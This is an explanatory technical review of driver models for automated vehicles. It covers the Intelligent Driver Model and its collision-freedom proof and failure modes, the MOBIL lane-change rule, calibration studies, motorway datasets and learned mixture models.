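# Rule-based, black-box and hybrid driver models for automated vehicles: expressiveness and safe behaviour

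## What driver models are for, and the trade-off they are said to face

A driver model is a formula or computer program that takes in a traffic situation and predicts how hard a driver will accelerate or brake and which way they will steer. Some models return a single action, while others return a probability distribution over actions, because the same person at the same distance behind the same lorry does not always do the same thing. Researchers have built driver models since at least the 1950s, at first to study traffic flow, and developers of automated vehicles have since found several new uses for them.

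*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviewed 200 driver models and described them all in one framework. In this framework, a driver observes the surroundings imperfectly, and the observation changes the driver's internal state, which holds goals, habits and a mental picture of the road. The driver then acts based on that state, and the mechanics of the car turn the action into the next physical situation. A driver model is a set of explicit or implicit assumptions about these steps. The simplest models leave out the internal state and calculate acceleration directly from distance and speed.

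### Four uses, four standards

An automated vehicle has to predict what the people around it will do. If a car on a slip road is about to merge, the automated vehicle's next move depends on whether that driver will pull in ahead or wait. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how one large learned network predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the company's robotaxis.

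Developers also fill simulators with driver models, so that a vehicle under test meets traffic that reacts to it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a calculation from German statistics on fatal accidents that a vehicle tested on real roads would need to drive 6.62 billion kilometres to prove itself about twice as good as human drivers. Simulators can also easily repeat situations that are hard to arrange on a real road, such as a car suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway, an example given in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

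A driver model can also control a vehicle. Adaptive cruise control uses basic car-following rules to keep its distance from the car ahead (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023, *Car-Following Models*). In a fully automated vehicle, the planner chooses the path and speed, and it may be a driver model or contain one.

Regulators also use driver models as a benchmark for approval. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, measures a system against a model of a careful and competent human driver. Simulations show which cut-ins (lane changes by another vehicle into the space just ahead) such a driver could handle without a collision, and testers use those results as a standard for the automated system.

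A model that is good for one of these jobs can be bad for another. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain the difference in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, which set up a public competition for simulated road users. A predictor should be accurate and cover the range of things a driver might plausibly do. A planner should be safe and comfortable and make progress along its route. Simulated traffic should be realistic, meaning it matches the full distribution of human behaviour.

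That distribution includes mistakes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a roundabout to show why they matter. If the distances between simulated cars do not follow the distribution found on the real road, and the simulator therefore produces too few crashes, a vehicle tested there will look safer than it is. So some researchers add mistakes on purpose, although the same mistakes would be unacceptable in a planner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give every simulated vehicle a small probability, at each time step, of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. They then adjust the probabilities of the different human errors until the mix of crash types resembles real accident statistics.

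Too much caution also causes problems. Montali and colleagues complain that simulated drivers which follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula published in 2000, are too accommodating, while cars that replay a recording are far too aggressive because they never give way. A readiness to yield that spoils a simulation may be welcome in a planner. The approval benchmark needs a reference driver somewhere in between, since Wang and colleagues note that a careless one would let risky vehicles pass and an overcautious one would push manufacturers towards vehicles that hardly make progress.

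### Three kinds of model, three properties

In a rule-based model, experts choose the form of the equations, and the few parameters have a physical meaning. Peter Gipps published a typical example in 1981. In his formula, the driver picks the lower of two speeds: the speed reached by accelerating towards the desired speed, and the highest speed from which the car can still stop safely if the car ahead brakes. The parameters include the driver's reaction time, the desired speed and the hardest braking the driver is willing to do.

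Brown and colleagues define a black-box model as one with many parameters that nobody can interpret individually. Training sets these parameters by minimising a loss function, which measures the mismatch between the model's output and the training data. Neural networks are the usual example. Hybrid models combine written rules with learned parts. Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, keep a written rule and learn its parameters from recorded driving. Waymo instead uses a learned driver and passes its proposed paths through a separate layer of checks.

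It helps to distinguish a driver model's interpretability, safety and expressiveness, because people often praise rule-based models as "interpretable and safe" as if the two were one property.

- **Expressiveness** is the range of driving behaviour that a model can reproduce when its parameters change.
- **Interpretability** is the degree to which a person can read from the model why it acts as it does.
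- **A guarantee** is a property, such as never colliding, that follows from the model's form under stated assumptions.

A rule by the traffic theorist Gordon Newell shows what a guarantee looks like. The following car repeats the path of the car ahead, a little later and a little further back:

follower's position at time (t + τ) = leader's position at time t − d

Here τ is a delay and d is a distance, measured from front bumper to front bumper. If the leader never reverses, then at time t + τ it is at least as far along the road as it was at time t, and so at least d ahead of the follower. The two cars therefore cannot collide as long as d exceeds the length of the leading car. This two-line proof covers every speed, including speeds nobody has recorded, but it depends on its assumptions and fails if a third car cuts in closer than d. The rule also has limited expressiveness. Changing τ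 and d changes how closely the follower follows, but the follower never brakes harder than the leader did.

A driver model can have either interpretability or a safety guarantee without the other. A model in which every car holds its present speed is about as easy to interpret as a model can be, but it will hit the back of a queue. If an uninterpretable neural network is combined with an emergency brake that has a proven stopping rule, the combination may be provably unable to hit the car ahead, even though nobody can explain why the network outputs a command to accelerate.

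A model that is written out explicitly can still become too complex to read. In *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, a set of research workshop notes, Cornelisse (2025) asks whether a model with 20 interacting parameters is still interpretable, given how few variables a person can hold in mind. The workshop's participants evidently did not agree on what "interpretable" means.

### The trade-off as an argument

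The usual view is that a developer must choose between closeness to human driving and safe behaviour. Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020), in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, put the case compactly. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Models with many parameters can capture the nuances of individual driving.
2. Behaviour learned from data is unreliable, and sometimes dangerous, in under-represented states, meaning traffic situations with few or no examples in the training data.
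3. The good behaviour of a rule-based model comes from its form, which experts wrote, and the form still applies in those states.
4. Rule-based models have few parameters, and this limits the nuance they can capture.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues qualify most of this with "often", "usually" and "in many cases". Surveys broadly agree with them. Wang and colleagues describe deep-learning models as accurate but poor at generalising. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that rules such as the IDM reproduce important features of aggregate traffic but capture the variety of individual drivers poorly.

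Even if all four premises are true, the forced choice does not follow. Premises 1 and 4 concern the number of parameters, while premises 2 and 3 concern where the behaviour comes from, so together they do not rule out a model with many parameters and a safe form. They also do not require a rule to use the same parameter values for every driver. The 2020 paper keeps the IDM but estimates some of its parameters afresh for each driver.

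The premises themselves are also open to doubt. According to Zhang and colleagues, Newell's two-parameter rule is often more accurate than much more complicated rules, so having few parameters may be less of a drawback than premise 4 suggests. A formula that still applies in a strange situation may not give a sensible answer there. The eight cases below, from the IDM to the planners and regulations of 2026, test each premise.

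The dispute is also commercial. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, says that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has the most driverless experience, which gives its claim some weight, but neither the interview nor the company's accompanying post gives figures for the systems it rejected. Axios also observes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour the company with the longest head start.

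### How researchers test a driver model

In open-loop testing, the tester gives a model a stretch of recorded traffic and measures how far its forecast for the next few seconds is from what the real driver did. The recorded traffic does not respond to the forecast, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay.

In closed-loop testing, the model's actions affect the situations it faces next, so small errors can build on one another. A simulated car that ends one step half a metre too close to the car ahead begins the next step half a metre too close. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of learned driving models, describes how errors compound in models that copy human driving once they leave the situations that human drivers got themselves into. This bears directly on premise 2, because a learned model's own small mistakes can take it into an under-represented state on an ordinary road, without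 any unusual event.

The commonest measure of closeness is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For N vehicles at a given moment,

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (simulated position − recorded position)² ]

and the same formula works for speeds. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If three cars are each 1 metre off and a fourth is 5 metres off, the average error is 2 metres but the RMSE is about 2.6. Researchers can apply RMSE to closed-loop runs as well, by letting the model drive for some seconds and then measuring how far it has strayed from the recording.

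RMSE has two well-known weaknesses. It penalises a model for doing something reasonable that the recorded driver did not do. It also ignores what lies between the predicted and recorded positions. An error of 2 metres in a jam may put a car into the back of the one ahead, while an error of 8 metres on an empty motorway harms no one. So researchers count collisions separately, and some, including Bhattacharyya and colleagues, also count hard braking and departures from the road. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports both collision rate and distance error every half second up to six seconds, to show when a model starts to drift. However, a collision count on its own is easy to game. Montali and colleagues point out that simulated cars that never move can bring it down to zero.

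*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that plain distance errors in open-loop tests do not reliably predict closed-loop driving. The paper also compares published scores from two benchmarks and finds that a composite open-loop score does much better, with a rank correlation with closed-loop results of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. For the part of that score that measures collisions, the correlation is only 0.45. These figures are based on eight planners, so they are suggestive at best.

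### Two motorway datasets

Many tests of motorway driver models use one or both of two collections of recorded traffic. NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) is a US Department of Transportation programme. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight cameras on a 36-storey building in Los Angeles filmed 640 metres of freeway from 7:50 to 8:35 on a June morning in 2005. The agency's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) describes a similar recording from an April afternoon in Emeryville, near San Francisco. Both recordings cover traffic as congestion builds and then full congestion.

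The other collection, highD, comes from Germany. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, flew a camera drone beside motorways around Cologne, in sunny and windless weather, and extracted the path of every vehicle from the video. They compare their data with the two NGSIM freeways:

| | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| Recording time | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Sites | 2 | 6 |
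| Lanes per direction | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Positions per second | 10 | 25 |
| Vehicles | 9,206 | 110,000 |
| Share of trucks | 3% | 23% |
| Total distance driven | 5,071 km | 45,000 km |
| Total time driven | 174 hours | 447 hours |
| Lane changes per vehicle | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Dividing distance by time gives an average speed of about 29 km/h in NGSIM and about 100 km/h in highD. No vehicle in the NGSIM recordings averaged more than 75 km/h, although the limit was 105 km/h, so fast driving is under-represented there. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which searched highD for situations relevant to Regulation 157, notes that highD contains mainly faster driving and would be more useful with more traffic jams.

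The datasets also differ in quality. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, call NGSIM the de facto standard of its field, but the raw data contain impossible accelerations and collisions that never happened. Krajewski and colleagues trace many of these errors to the way the original software tracked vehicles and joined images from neighbouring cameras. They report an average position error below 3 centimetres in their own data, but their drone kept a typical vehicle in view for only 13.6 seconds, a short time in which to learn one driver's habits.

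Both contain almost no real crashes. Yan and colleagues put the human crash rate at about one per million miles, and at that rate all of highD would contain about 0.03 crashes.

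## The Intelligent Driver Model: what a five-parameter rule guarantees

The formula of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) determines its behaviour at short distances. The model therefore does not depend on recordings of real driving, which contain almost no crashes and so cannot show how drivers behave in the last second before one. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the IDM in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to explain traffic jams on German motorways. They listed freedom from accidents among its advantages, but this holds only under assumptions that no real car satisfies.

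### The formula

The IDM has three inputs: the follower's speed v, the gap s from its front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and the closing speed Δv, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's. The output is an acceleration:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here s* is the desired gap, which changes with the situation:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The five parameters are:

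- **v₀**, the desired speed on an empty road
- **T**, the desired time gap to the leader
- **s₀**, the minimum gap, which drivers keep even in standing traffic
- **a**, the maximum acceleration
- **b**, the comfortable braking rate, written as a positive number

The exponent 4 sets how early the acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed. It could be treated as a sixth parameter, but Treiber and colleagues keep it fixed.

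On an empty road the gap is very large, so the last term in the bracket vanishes. The car accelerates at rate a from standstill, then more gently as it approaches v₀. In traffic, the last term depends on the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap. If the two are equal, that term alone cancels the 1 and the car stops accelerating.

For example, suppose a driver with v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 3 m/s² and b = 2 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s with a 30 m gap to the leader. If the leader also does 20 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the desired gap is 2 + 20 = 22 m. The bracket comes to 1 − 0.20 − 0.54, and the output is about +0.8 m/s². If the leader does only 15 m/s, the closing speed of 5 m/s adds about 20 m to the desired gap. The actual gap is now much too short, so the output is about −3.6 m/s².

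Because the formula adds the speed term to the gap term, a follower settles at a gap longer than s*. At 20 m/s, the example driver settles at 24.6 m instead of 22 m. Behind a leader at 29 m/s, just under the desired speed, the steady gap is 87 m. That is a time gap of three seconds, although the driver's desired time gap is one second.

### Writing down a driver

Each parameter has a physical meaning, so a modeller can describe a driver without fitting the model to data. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) describe four types of driver this way in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. The last two rows of the table below come from applying the formula to their values.

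| | Normal | Timid | Aggressive | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 | 85 |
| Time gap T (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum gap s₀ (m) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Comfortable braking b (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Steady gap at 20 m/s (m) | 34 | 47 | 22 | 63 |
| Output at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a car at 15 m/s (m/s²) | −4.7 | −8.3 | −2.0 | −5.4 |

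The timid driver brakes hardest because it normally keeps a gap of more than 30 m at that speed. When another vehicle changes lanes and leaves it only 30 m, it brakes as if in an emergency. The label "timid" therefore describes the parameters well but does not predict the behaviour in every situation. Even with only five parameters, a reader has to calculate the driver's response.

Kesting and colleagues suggest varying each parameter randomly by 20% so that the simulated drivers differ. They also model how frustration changes a driver over time. In a jam, the time gap T grows to as much as 1.8 times its normal value, with a memory of about five minutes.

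Treiber and colleagues examined about 100 traffic breakdowns on German motorways and simulated representative cases with the Intelligent Driver Model, using measurements only from the two ends of stretches up to 13 km long. With identical drivers and only T varying from place to place, the simulations qualitatively reproduced the observed kinds of jam, including stop-and-go waves that travel backwards at about 15 km/h. These results are evidence about aggregate traffic, but they provide little evidence about individual drivers.

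### Why the squared term prevents a collision

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle, so that the closing speed equals its own speed. The constant braking that would just stop it in time is

b_k = v² / (2s)

At high speed the last part of the desired gap dominates. Putting that part into the IDM formula and ignoring the rest gives

braking ≈ b_k² / b

With b = 2 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the car behaves as follows:

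| Distance to obstacle | Braking needed (b_k) | IDM braking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 100 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

At 200 m the car brakes less than it needs to, so the need grows as the obstacle approaches. At 50 m it brakes twice as hard as it needs to, so the need shrinks. Differentiating b_k with respect to time confirms this:

rate of change of b_k = (v × b_k) / (s × b) × (b − b_k)

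The sign depends only on whether b_k is below or above b. From either side, the required braking therefore moves towards the comfortable rate.

Squaring the gap term is essential. If the exponent were 1, with the constants adjusted to match, the car would brake exactly as hard as necessary, so an emergency would never ease. With an exponent below 1, the car would brake too weakly in emergencies, when b_k exceeds b. Treiber and colleagues note that exponents of 1 or less would provoke collisions.

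The closing speed is also essential. The earlier optimal velocity model reacts only to the gap. According to Treiber and colleagues, with typical values for its other parameters, it avoids crashes only if drivers adapt their speed on a time scale below 0.9 seconds, whereas realistic values range from 10 seconds in cities to 40 seconds on motorways.

That argument covers a stationary obstacle. Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, proved a more general result, for a leader that speeds up and slows down in any way but never reverses. Their proof concentrates on the times when the follower is the faster car. At those times the desired gap is at least s₀, so if g is the gap and g″ its second derivative,

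g″ ≥ B + a s₀² / g²

where B is the leader's lowest acceleration minus a, and normally negative. Multiplying by the rate of change g′, which is negative while the cars approach each other, and integrating gives

½ (g′)² ≤ A + B g − a s₀² / g

The constant A depends on the starting gap, the starting speeds and B. The left side is a square, so it cannot be negative, but the right side falls towards minus infinity as g approaches zero. So g cannot reach zero, and the point at which the right side turns negative gives a minimum distance.

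Like the guarantee for Newell's rule, this one holds however the leader brakes. The proof uses only the s₀ term of the desired gap. The time-gap and closing-speed terms make the follower brake earlier and more smoothly.

### The assumptions

The guarantee assumes that the follower reacts without delay, perceives the gap and both speeds correctly, can brake as hard as the formula requires, and stays in a lane that nobody else enters.

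To see what unlimited braking means, suppose that the example driver is doing 20 m/s when a car at a steady 5 m/s appears 10 m ahead. The desired gap jumps to 83 m, more than eight times the actual gap, and the formula returns about −205 m/s². That is some twenty times the acceleration of gravity. The theorem still holds, and for these values it promises a minimum distance of about 8 centimetres. (The true minimum is larger, since the proof discards most of the braking.)

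A real car might manage 8 m/s². To lose the 15 m/s of closing speed at that rate, it needs

15² / (2 × 8) ≈ 14 m

and it has 10. It hits the leader after 0.9 seconds, still going about 8 m/s faster. No other formula would have done better from that starting point, so the crash is hardly a fault in the IDM. What the example shows is that "collision-free" describes the equations, and that the equations contain a car with impossible brakes. A driver could only have avoided the crash by acting earlier, and the IDM has no term for what another car might do next. It reacts to the leader's present speed, unlike rules that keep a worst-case safe distance.

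The other assumptions are just as easy to break. With a reaction time of one second, the follower in this example gets 15 m closer to the vehicle ahead before it brakes. Misperceiving the gap undermines the guarantee more subtly. The proof relies on a term that grows without limit as the gap closes, but a driver who overestimates every gap by 2 m still perceives a 2 m gap at contact, so the term stays finite and the proof no longer holds.

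### Cars that reverse

The theorem also holds only for as long as the equations have a solution, and Albeaik and colleagues show that the solution sometimes ceases to exist.

Suppose that the follower is stationary and closer to the leader than s₀. The formula then reduces to

acceleration = a × [1 − (s₀/s)²]

which is negative. With the example parameters and a gap of 1 m, a stationary car receives an acceleration of −9 m/s² and shoots backwards to restore its 2 m gap. Nothing in the equations forbids negative speeds.

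A reversing car's velocity can even go to minus infinity within a finite time. The term (v/v₀)⁴, which is meant to stop the car exceeding its desired speed v₀, has an even exponent, so it is the same for forward and backward motion. Once the car reverses faster than v₀, the term accelerates it further backwards. In one of the paper's simulations, with both cars starting at rest 1 m apart, the velocity goes to minus infinity after about 1.06 seconds.

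Reversing is the more worrying defect because a motorway simulation with sensible parameters is much more likely to contain cars that creep backwards than cars with infinite speed. Reversing needs only a short gap. The paper's general proof of the runaway to infinite speed also needs a desired speed below roughly s₀/T, which is about walking pace for ordinary values. The paper's simulation uses a desired speed of 1 m/s.

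In a single lane, followers that start at a sensible distance can reasonably be expected to stay out of such positions. But a lane change can cut a follower's gap from 30 m to 1 m in one time step, and Albeaik and colleagues note that bad starting states may be frequent at lane changes and slip roads.

Simulation programs handle the problem by clipping, or replacing an impossible value with the nearest permitted one. Albeaik and colleagues mention two widely used traffic simulators, SUMO and Aimsun. Some clipping is hard to avoid because a simulator advances in steps, typically of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the IDM. In the emergency example, one 0.1-second step at −205 m/s² takes the car from 20 m/s to about −0.5 m/s. However, the theorem applies to the original IDM, and a clipped IDM is a different model, so developers who use the IDM for simulated traffic or as a planner may be relying on a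 property that their software does not have.

Albeaik and colleagues test several repairs in the equations themselves. These are the main ones:

| Repair | What it achieves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treat negative speeds as zero | The car stays put instead of reversing | A hidden speed variable goes on falling and must climb back, so the car starts late |
| The same, plus a limit on braking | A solution always exists | The follower can drive straight through the leader |
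| Fade out the gap term as speed nears zero | Speed never turns negative, and a minimum distance holds | The proof requires a leader that never stops, and somebody must choose the fading function |
| Set acceleration to zero when the car is stationary and closer than s₀ | Speed never turns negative, and the original minimum distance holds | The acceleration jumps |

The last repair seems the best of these because it changes nothing while the car is moving and adds no parameter, and the result extends to a whole column of cars. The limit on braking in the second row is the most realistic change in the table, since every car has one, but it is also the change that destroys the guarantee.

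### MOBIL, the lane-change rule

The IDM controls only acceleration and braking. For lane changes, it is usually paired with MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane changes"), which Kesting and colleagues describe as a way of reusing the car-following formula. MOBIL calculates the accelerations that the IDM would give each affected car before and after the lane change, and applies two tests to them.

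The safety test concerns the car that would end up behind. Its braking after the lane change must not exceed a limit of about 4 m/s². The incentive test is

own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

where each gain is the acceleration after the change minus the acceleration before it, and p is a politeness factor. Typical values of p run from 0, for an egoist, to about 0.5, and a typical threshold is 0.2 m/s².

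Suppose the example driver is doing 20 m/s, 30 m behind a lorry doing 19 m/s, with nobody behind. In the next lane, one car is 30 m ahead and another is 20 m behind, both doing 20 m/s. Changing lane raises the driver's acceleration from 0.1 to 0.8 m/s², a gain of about 0.65. The new follower goes from accelerating at 1.9 m/s² to braking at 1.2 m/s², a loss of about 3.1. Whether the driver changes lane depends on the one extra parameter, p. An egoist (p = 0) changes lane, since 0.65 exceeds the threshold. With p = 0.5, the sum is about −0.9, so the driver stays behind the lorry.

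The safety test inherits the IDM's sensitivity to closing speed. With the example parameters, a new follower travelling at the same 20 m/s as the car cutting in needs a gap of about 15 m, while one approaching at 25 m/s needs about 39 m. The cut-in that led to an acceleration of −205 m/s² would fail the test by a wide margin.

Kesting and colleagues conclude that MOBIL excludes crashes caused by lane changes as long as the car-following model is itself crash-free. This extends the car-following model's guarantee from one lane to several, but it extends the model's weaknesses too. If a car is stationary in a jam and another squeezes in 1.4 m ahead of it, the IDM gives the stationary car an acceleration of −3.1 m/s². That is within the braking limit of 4 m/s², so the lane change passes MOBIL's safety test, but the gap is below s₀, so the stationary car starts to reverse. MOBIL also restrains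 only simulated drivers, and a human who cuts in on an automated vehicle does not apply MOBIL's safety test.

### What realism costs

An IDM driver is always attentive, judges distances exactly and reacts without delay. This behaviour is desirable in a planner, but it is a defect in the simulated traffic of a safety test. Kesting and colleagues noted in 2008 that collisions do occur in IDM-type simulations, for numerical or kinematic reasons, but cannot be used to explain or predict real ones.

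The obvious remedy is to add the human weaknesses back. Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?* (2026). They took five versions of the IDM and combined each with every permitted mixture of these additions:

- a delay in perception, either fixed or growing as the driver becomes overloaded
- errors in perceived speed, gap and closing speed
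- anticipation in time, with which a driver compensates for the delay by extrapolating
- anticipation in space, with which a driver watches up to three cars ahead
- adaptation, such as keeping a longer time gap when the task gets harder

This gave 160 combinations for each version and 800 models in all. They chose 109 recorded stretches of car-following: 35 from NGSIM, 40 from highD and 34 from Zen Traffic Data, a Japanese collection. They then adjusted each model's parameters to fit each stretch as closely as possible, which took 87,200 calibrations.

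Their first finding concerns how researchers compare models. Plots of the error distributions make the five basic versions look nearly identical. This is misleading, because each model does well on different drivers, and pooling the errors hides the differences. Punzo and colleagues instead treat each stretch as a contest and count how often each model comes first and last:

| Version | Difference from the IDM | Best on | Worst on |
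|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | | 10 | 44 |
| IDM+ | Takes the lower of the free-road and gap terms instead of adding them | 18 | 16 |
| I-IDM | Settles at exactly the desired gap | 3 | 39 |
| I-IDM+ | As I-IDM, but brakes at rate b or harder when too close at high speed | 21 | 7 |
| M-IDM | Combines IDM and I-IDM+ | 57 | 3 |

The winner, the M-IDM, is the team's own proposal. When the gap is at least as long as desired, it is the ordinary IDM. When the gap is too short, it drops the desired-speed term:

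acceleration = a × [1 − (s*/s)²]

and above a critical speed it also brakes at no less than the comfortable rate b. Consider the example driver at 20 m/s behind a leader at the same speed, and suppose that 20 m/s is above the critical speed. As the gap shrinks past 22 m, the output jumps from −0.6 to −2 m/s². A slight intrusion on the desired gap thus produces definite braking, where the IDM's response would change smoothly.

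The M-IDM fits individual drivers much better than the IDM does, and it keeps the squared gap term that prevents collisions. Its one extra parameter, the critical speed, has little influence. So the IDM's poor fit is partly due to its particular formula, and cannot be explained entirely by its few parameters or safe form.

The scores only measure how well each model fits the driving it was fitted to, since most of the recordings were too short to hold part back for a separate test. Punzo and colleagues also left out every stretch in which the follower or any of the three cars ahead changed lane, so the comparison doesn't cover cut-ins. The IDM did rank first on one measure, as its error depended least on which leader it was following, and the M-IDM ranked second.

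The human-factor additions improved the fit further. The team measured the error at the 85th percentile, near the bad end of the range, relative to the other models. For the M-IDM family, watching several cars ahead cut this error by 20% and added two parameters. Variable perception errors cut it by 34% and variable delay with anticipation by 32%, and each added ten parameters. The best combination of all four kinds of addition cut it by 81%. The team's preferred variant adds 17 parameters to those of the M-IDM, so Cornelisse's question about models with 20 interacting parameters has practical relevance. Each parameter still has a name and a meaning, but it is doubtful that anyone could predict the model's behaviour by reading them.

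In the first safety test, the leader brakes at 9 m/s² to a standstill, and the team samples the follower's parameters widely to find out whether the model can collide at all. The team rejects models that cannot, even though being unable to collide is usually considered a strength and is the property that Albeaik and colleagues proved.

In the second test, the followers drove behind recorded leaders, using parameters drawn from the calibrated values. Most of the models produced at least 100,000 rear-end collisions per 100 million kilometres, or one every 1,000 km. That is about ten thousand times the rate on the Italian motorway network that the team used for comparison, so the models were wildly unrealistic about accidents even though they had become excellent at reproducing ordinary driving.

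One cause is a fault in the rule that makes drivers watch several cars ahead. Adding this rule raised the collision rate in the simulations roughly tenfold, although drivers who watch more cars should crash less. The rule uses a weighted average of the spacings ahead. Punzo and colleagues suggest that when a car further up the road pulls away, the average grows, and the follower behaves as if it had more room than it has. Every part of the rule is readable, but it took a simulation to reveal the fault.

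Punzo and colleagues also infer a deeper cause, which is that accuracy in normal driving conflicts with realism in critical driving, so improving one must worsen the other. They base this on the finding that the parameters with the most influence on the fit, notably the constant errors in perceived speed and gap, also best separate runs with collisions from runs without. They recommend treating calibration as a search for the best compromises between the two goals.

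That inference goes further than the evidence, because a parameter can matter for two purposes and have the same best value for both. The team did not calculate the set of best compromises, which would show how severe the conflict is. The paper also raises a more ordinary explanation for the high collision rates, which is that the recordings contain essentially no collisions. Calibration does not penalise a perception error that improves the fit to 40 seconds of uneventful following, even if that error would cause a crash at the next hard stop. The plain IDM formula would have prevented that crash whatever its parameters were, but once delay and misperception are added, the outcome depends on parameter values that the data barely constrain.

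## Mixture models and neural networks trained to copy motorway drivers

Driver models learned entirely from recordings have no written formula to fall back on in an emergency. Three kinds are common in motorway research: Gaussian mixtures, plain neural networks, and mixture density networks, which combine the two. These models have an advantage over a single formula, but they can copy ordinary driving well and still crash.

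### Fitting a Gaussian mixture

A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve, which in several dimensions becomes a cloud of points that is densest at its centre. A Gaussian mixture describes data as a combination of several such clouds, called components. In *Development and Evaluation of Two Learning-Based Personalized Driver Models for Car-Following Behaviors*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate mixture to each of about 75 drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using 5,294 stretches of car-following, each longer than 50 seconds.

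Each recorded moment is a point. Its coordinates are the situation z (for example the gap, the closing speed and the driver's own speed) and the acceleration a that the driver chose. The mixture gives the joint density of the two:

p(z, a) = Σᵢ πᵢ × N(z, a; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

Here N is the Gaussian density, and component i has weight πᵢ, centre μᵢ and covariance matrix Cᵢ. The weights sum to one. The covariance matrix describes how wide the component is in each direction and how its coordinates vary together.

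The usual fitting method is expectation maximisation, which starts from a rough grouping of the points and then repeats two steps. The first step calculates the probability that each component produced each point. The second moves and reshapes each component to fit the points, weighting each point by that probability. The procedure stops when the fit no longer improves.

The modeller must also choose the number of components. A mixture with too few blurs different behaviours together, while one with too many overfits the training data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues show detailed results for only one driver. For that driver, the better of their two methods improved on unseen data up to ten components and then got slightly worse. A ten-component mixture over gap, closing speed, speed and acceleration has 149 free parameters, compared with five in the IDM.

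To use the mixture as a driver, a program fixes z at the current situation and calculates the conditional distribution of a. Each component supplies its own linear rule:

aᵢ(z) = component's mean acceleration + slopes × (z − component's mean situation)

The slopes come from the covariance matrix. The weight of each rule is that component's share of the density at z:

hᵢ(z) = πᵢ N(z; μᵢ, Cᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

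where the densities now cover the situation alone. The result is a patchwork of linear driving rules, each of which dominates in the situations where its component is densest.

A mixture density network uses a neural network to map z directly to the weights, centres and widths of a mixture over a, without modelling the joint density. Training adjusts the network until the recorded accelerations have a high probability. The network can represent curved relations between situation and action that a mixture of linear pieces would need many components to match. It can also handle many inputs, because it does not model how they are distributed. Leung, Schmerling and Pavone, in *Distributional Prediction of Human Driving Behaviours using Mixture Density Networks*, trained an early motorway version on the US 101 recordings.

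### "Brake" and "keep going"

Suppose that in one situation, half of the recorded drivers brake at 3 m/s² and the other half hold their speed. A network with a single output, trained to minimise squared error, learns to brake at 1.5 m/s², because that gives a mean squared error of 2.25, while either real action would give 4.5. No driver braked at that rate, and it may be too little for those who saw a hazard and too much for those who saw a clear road. A mixture model can represent both actions, with one component at −3 m/s² and another at 0.

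This gain in expressiveness has limits. *Rules of the Road* (2019) points out that two equally weighted Gaussians of the same width merge into a single peak at their average unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the example, each component's standard deviation must be below 1.5 m/s², or the most probable action is again the one in the middle.

The developer also has to keep the mixture's components separate when choosing an acceleration. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested two methods, one that returns the weighted average of the component rules, which is again −1.5 in the example, and one that returns the acceleration at the highest peak of the density. The averaging method had smaller errors, at best below 0.1 m/s² per prediction, while the peak method's errors were always above 0.1. However, the averaging method also kept track of which component the driver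 had probably been in a moment earlier, so the two methods differed in more than averaging. The comparison also used mean absolute error, which does not reward keeping the two options apart. In the example, −3, −1.5 and 0 all score the same.

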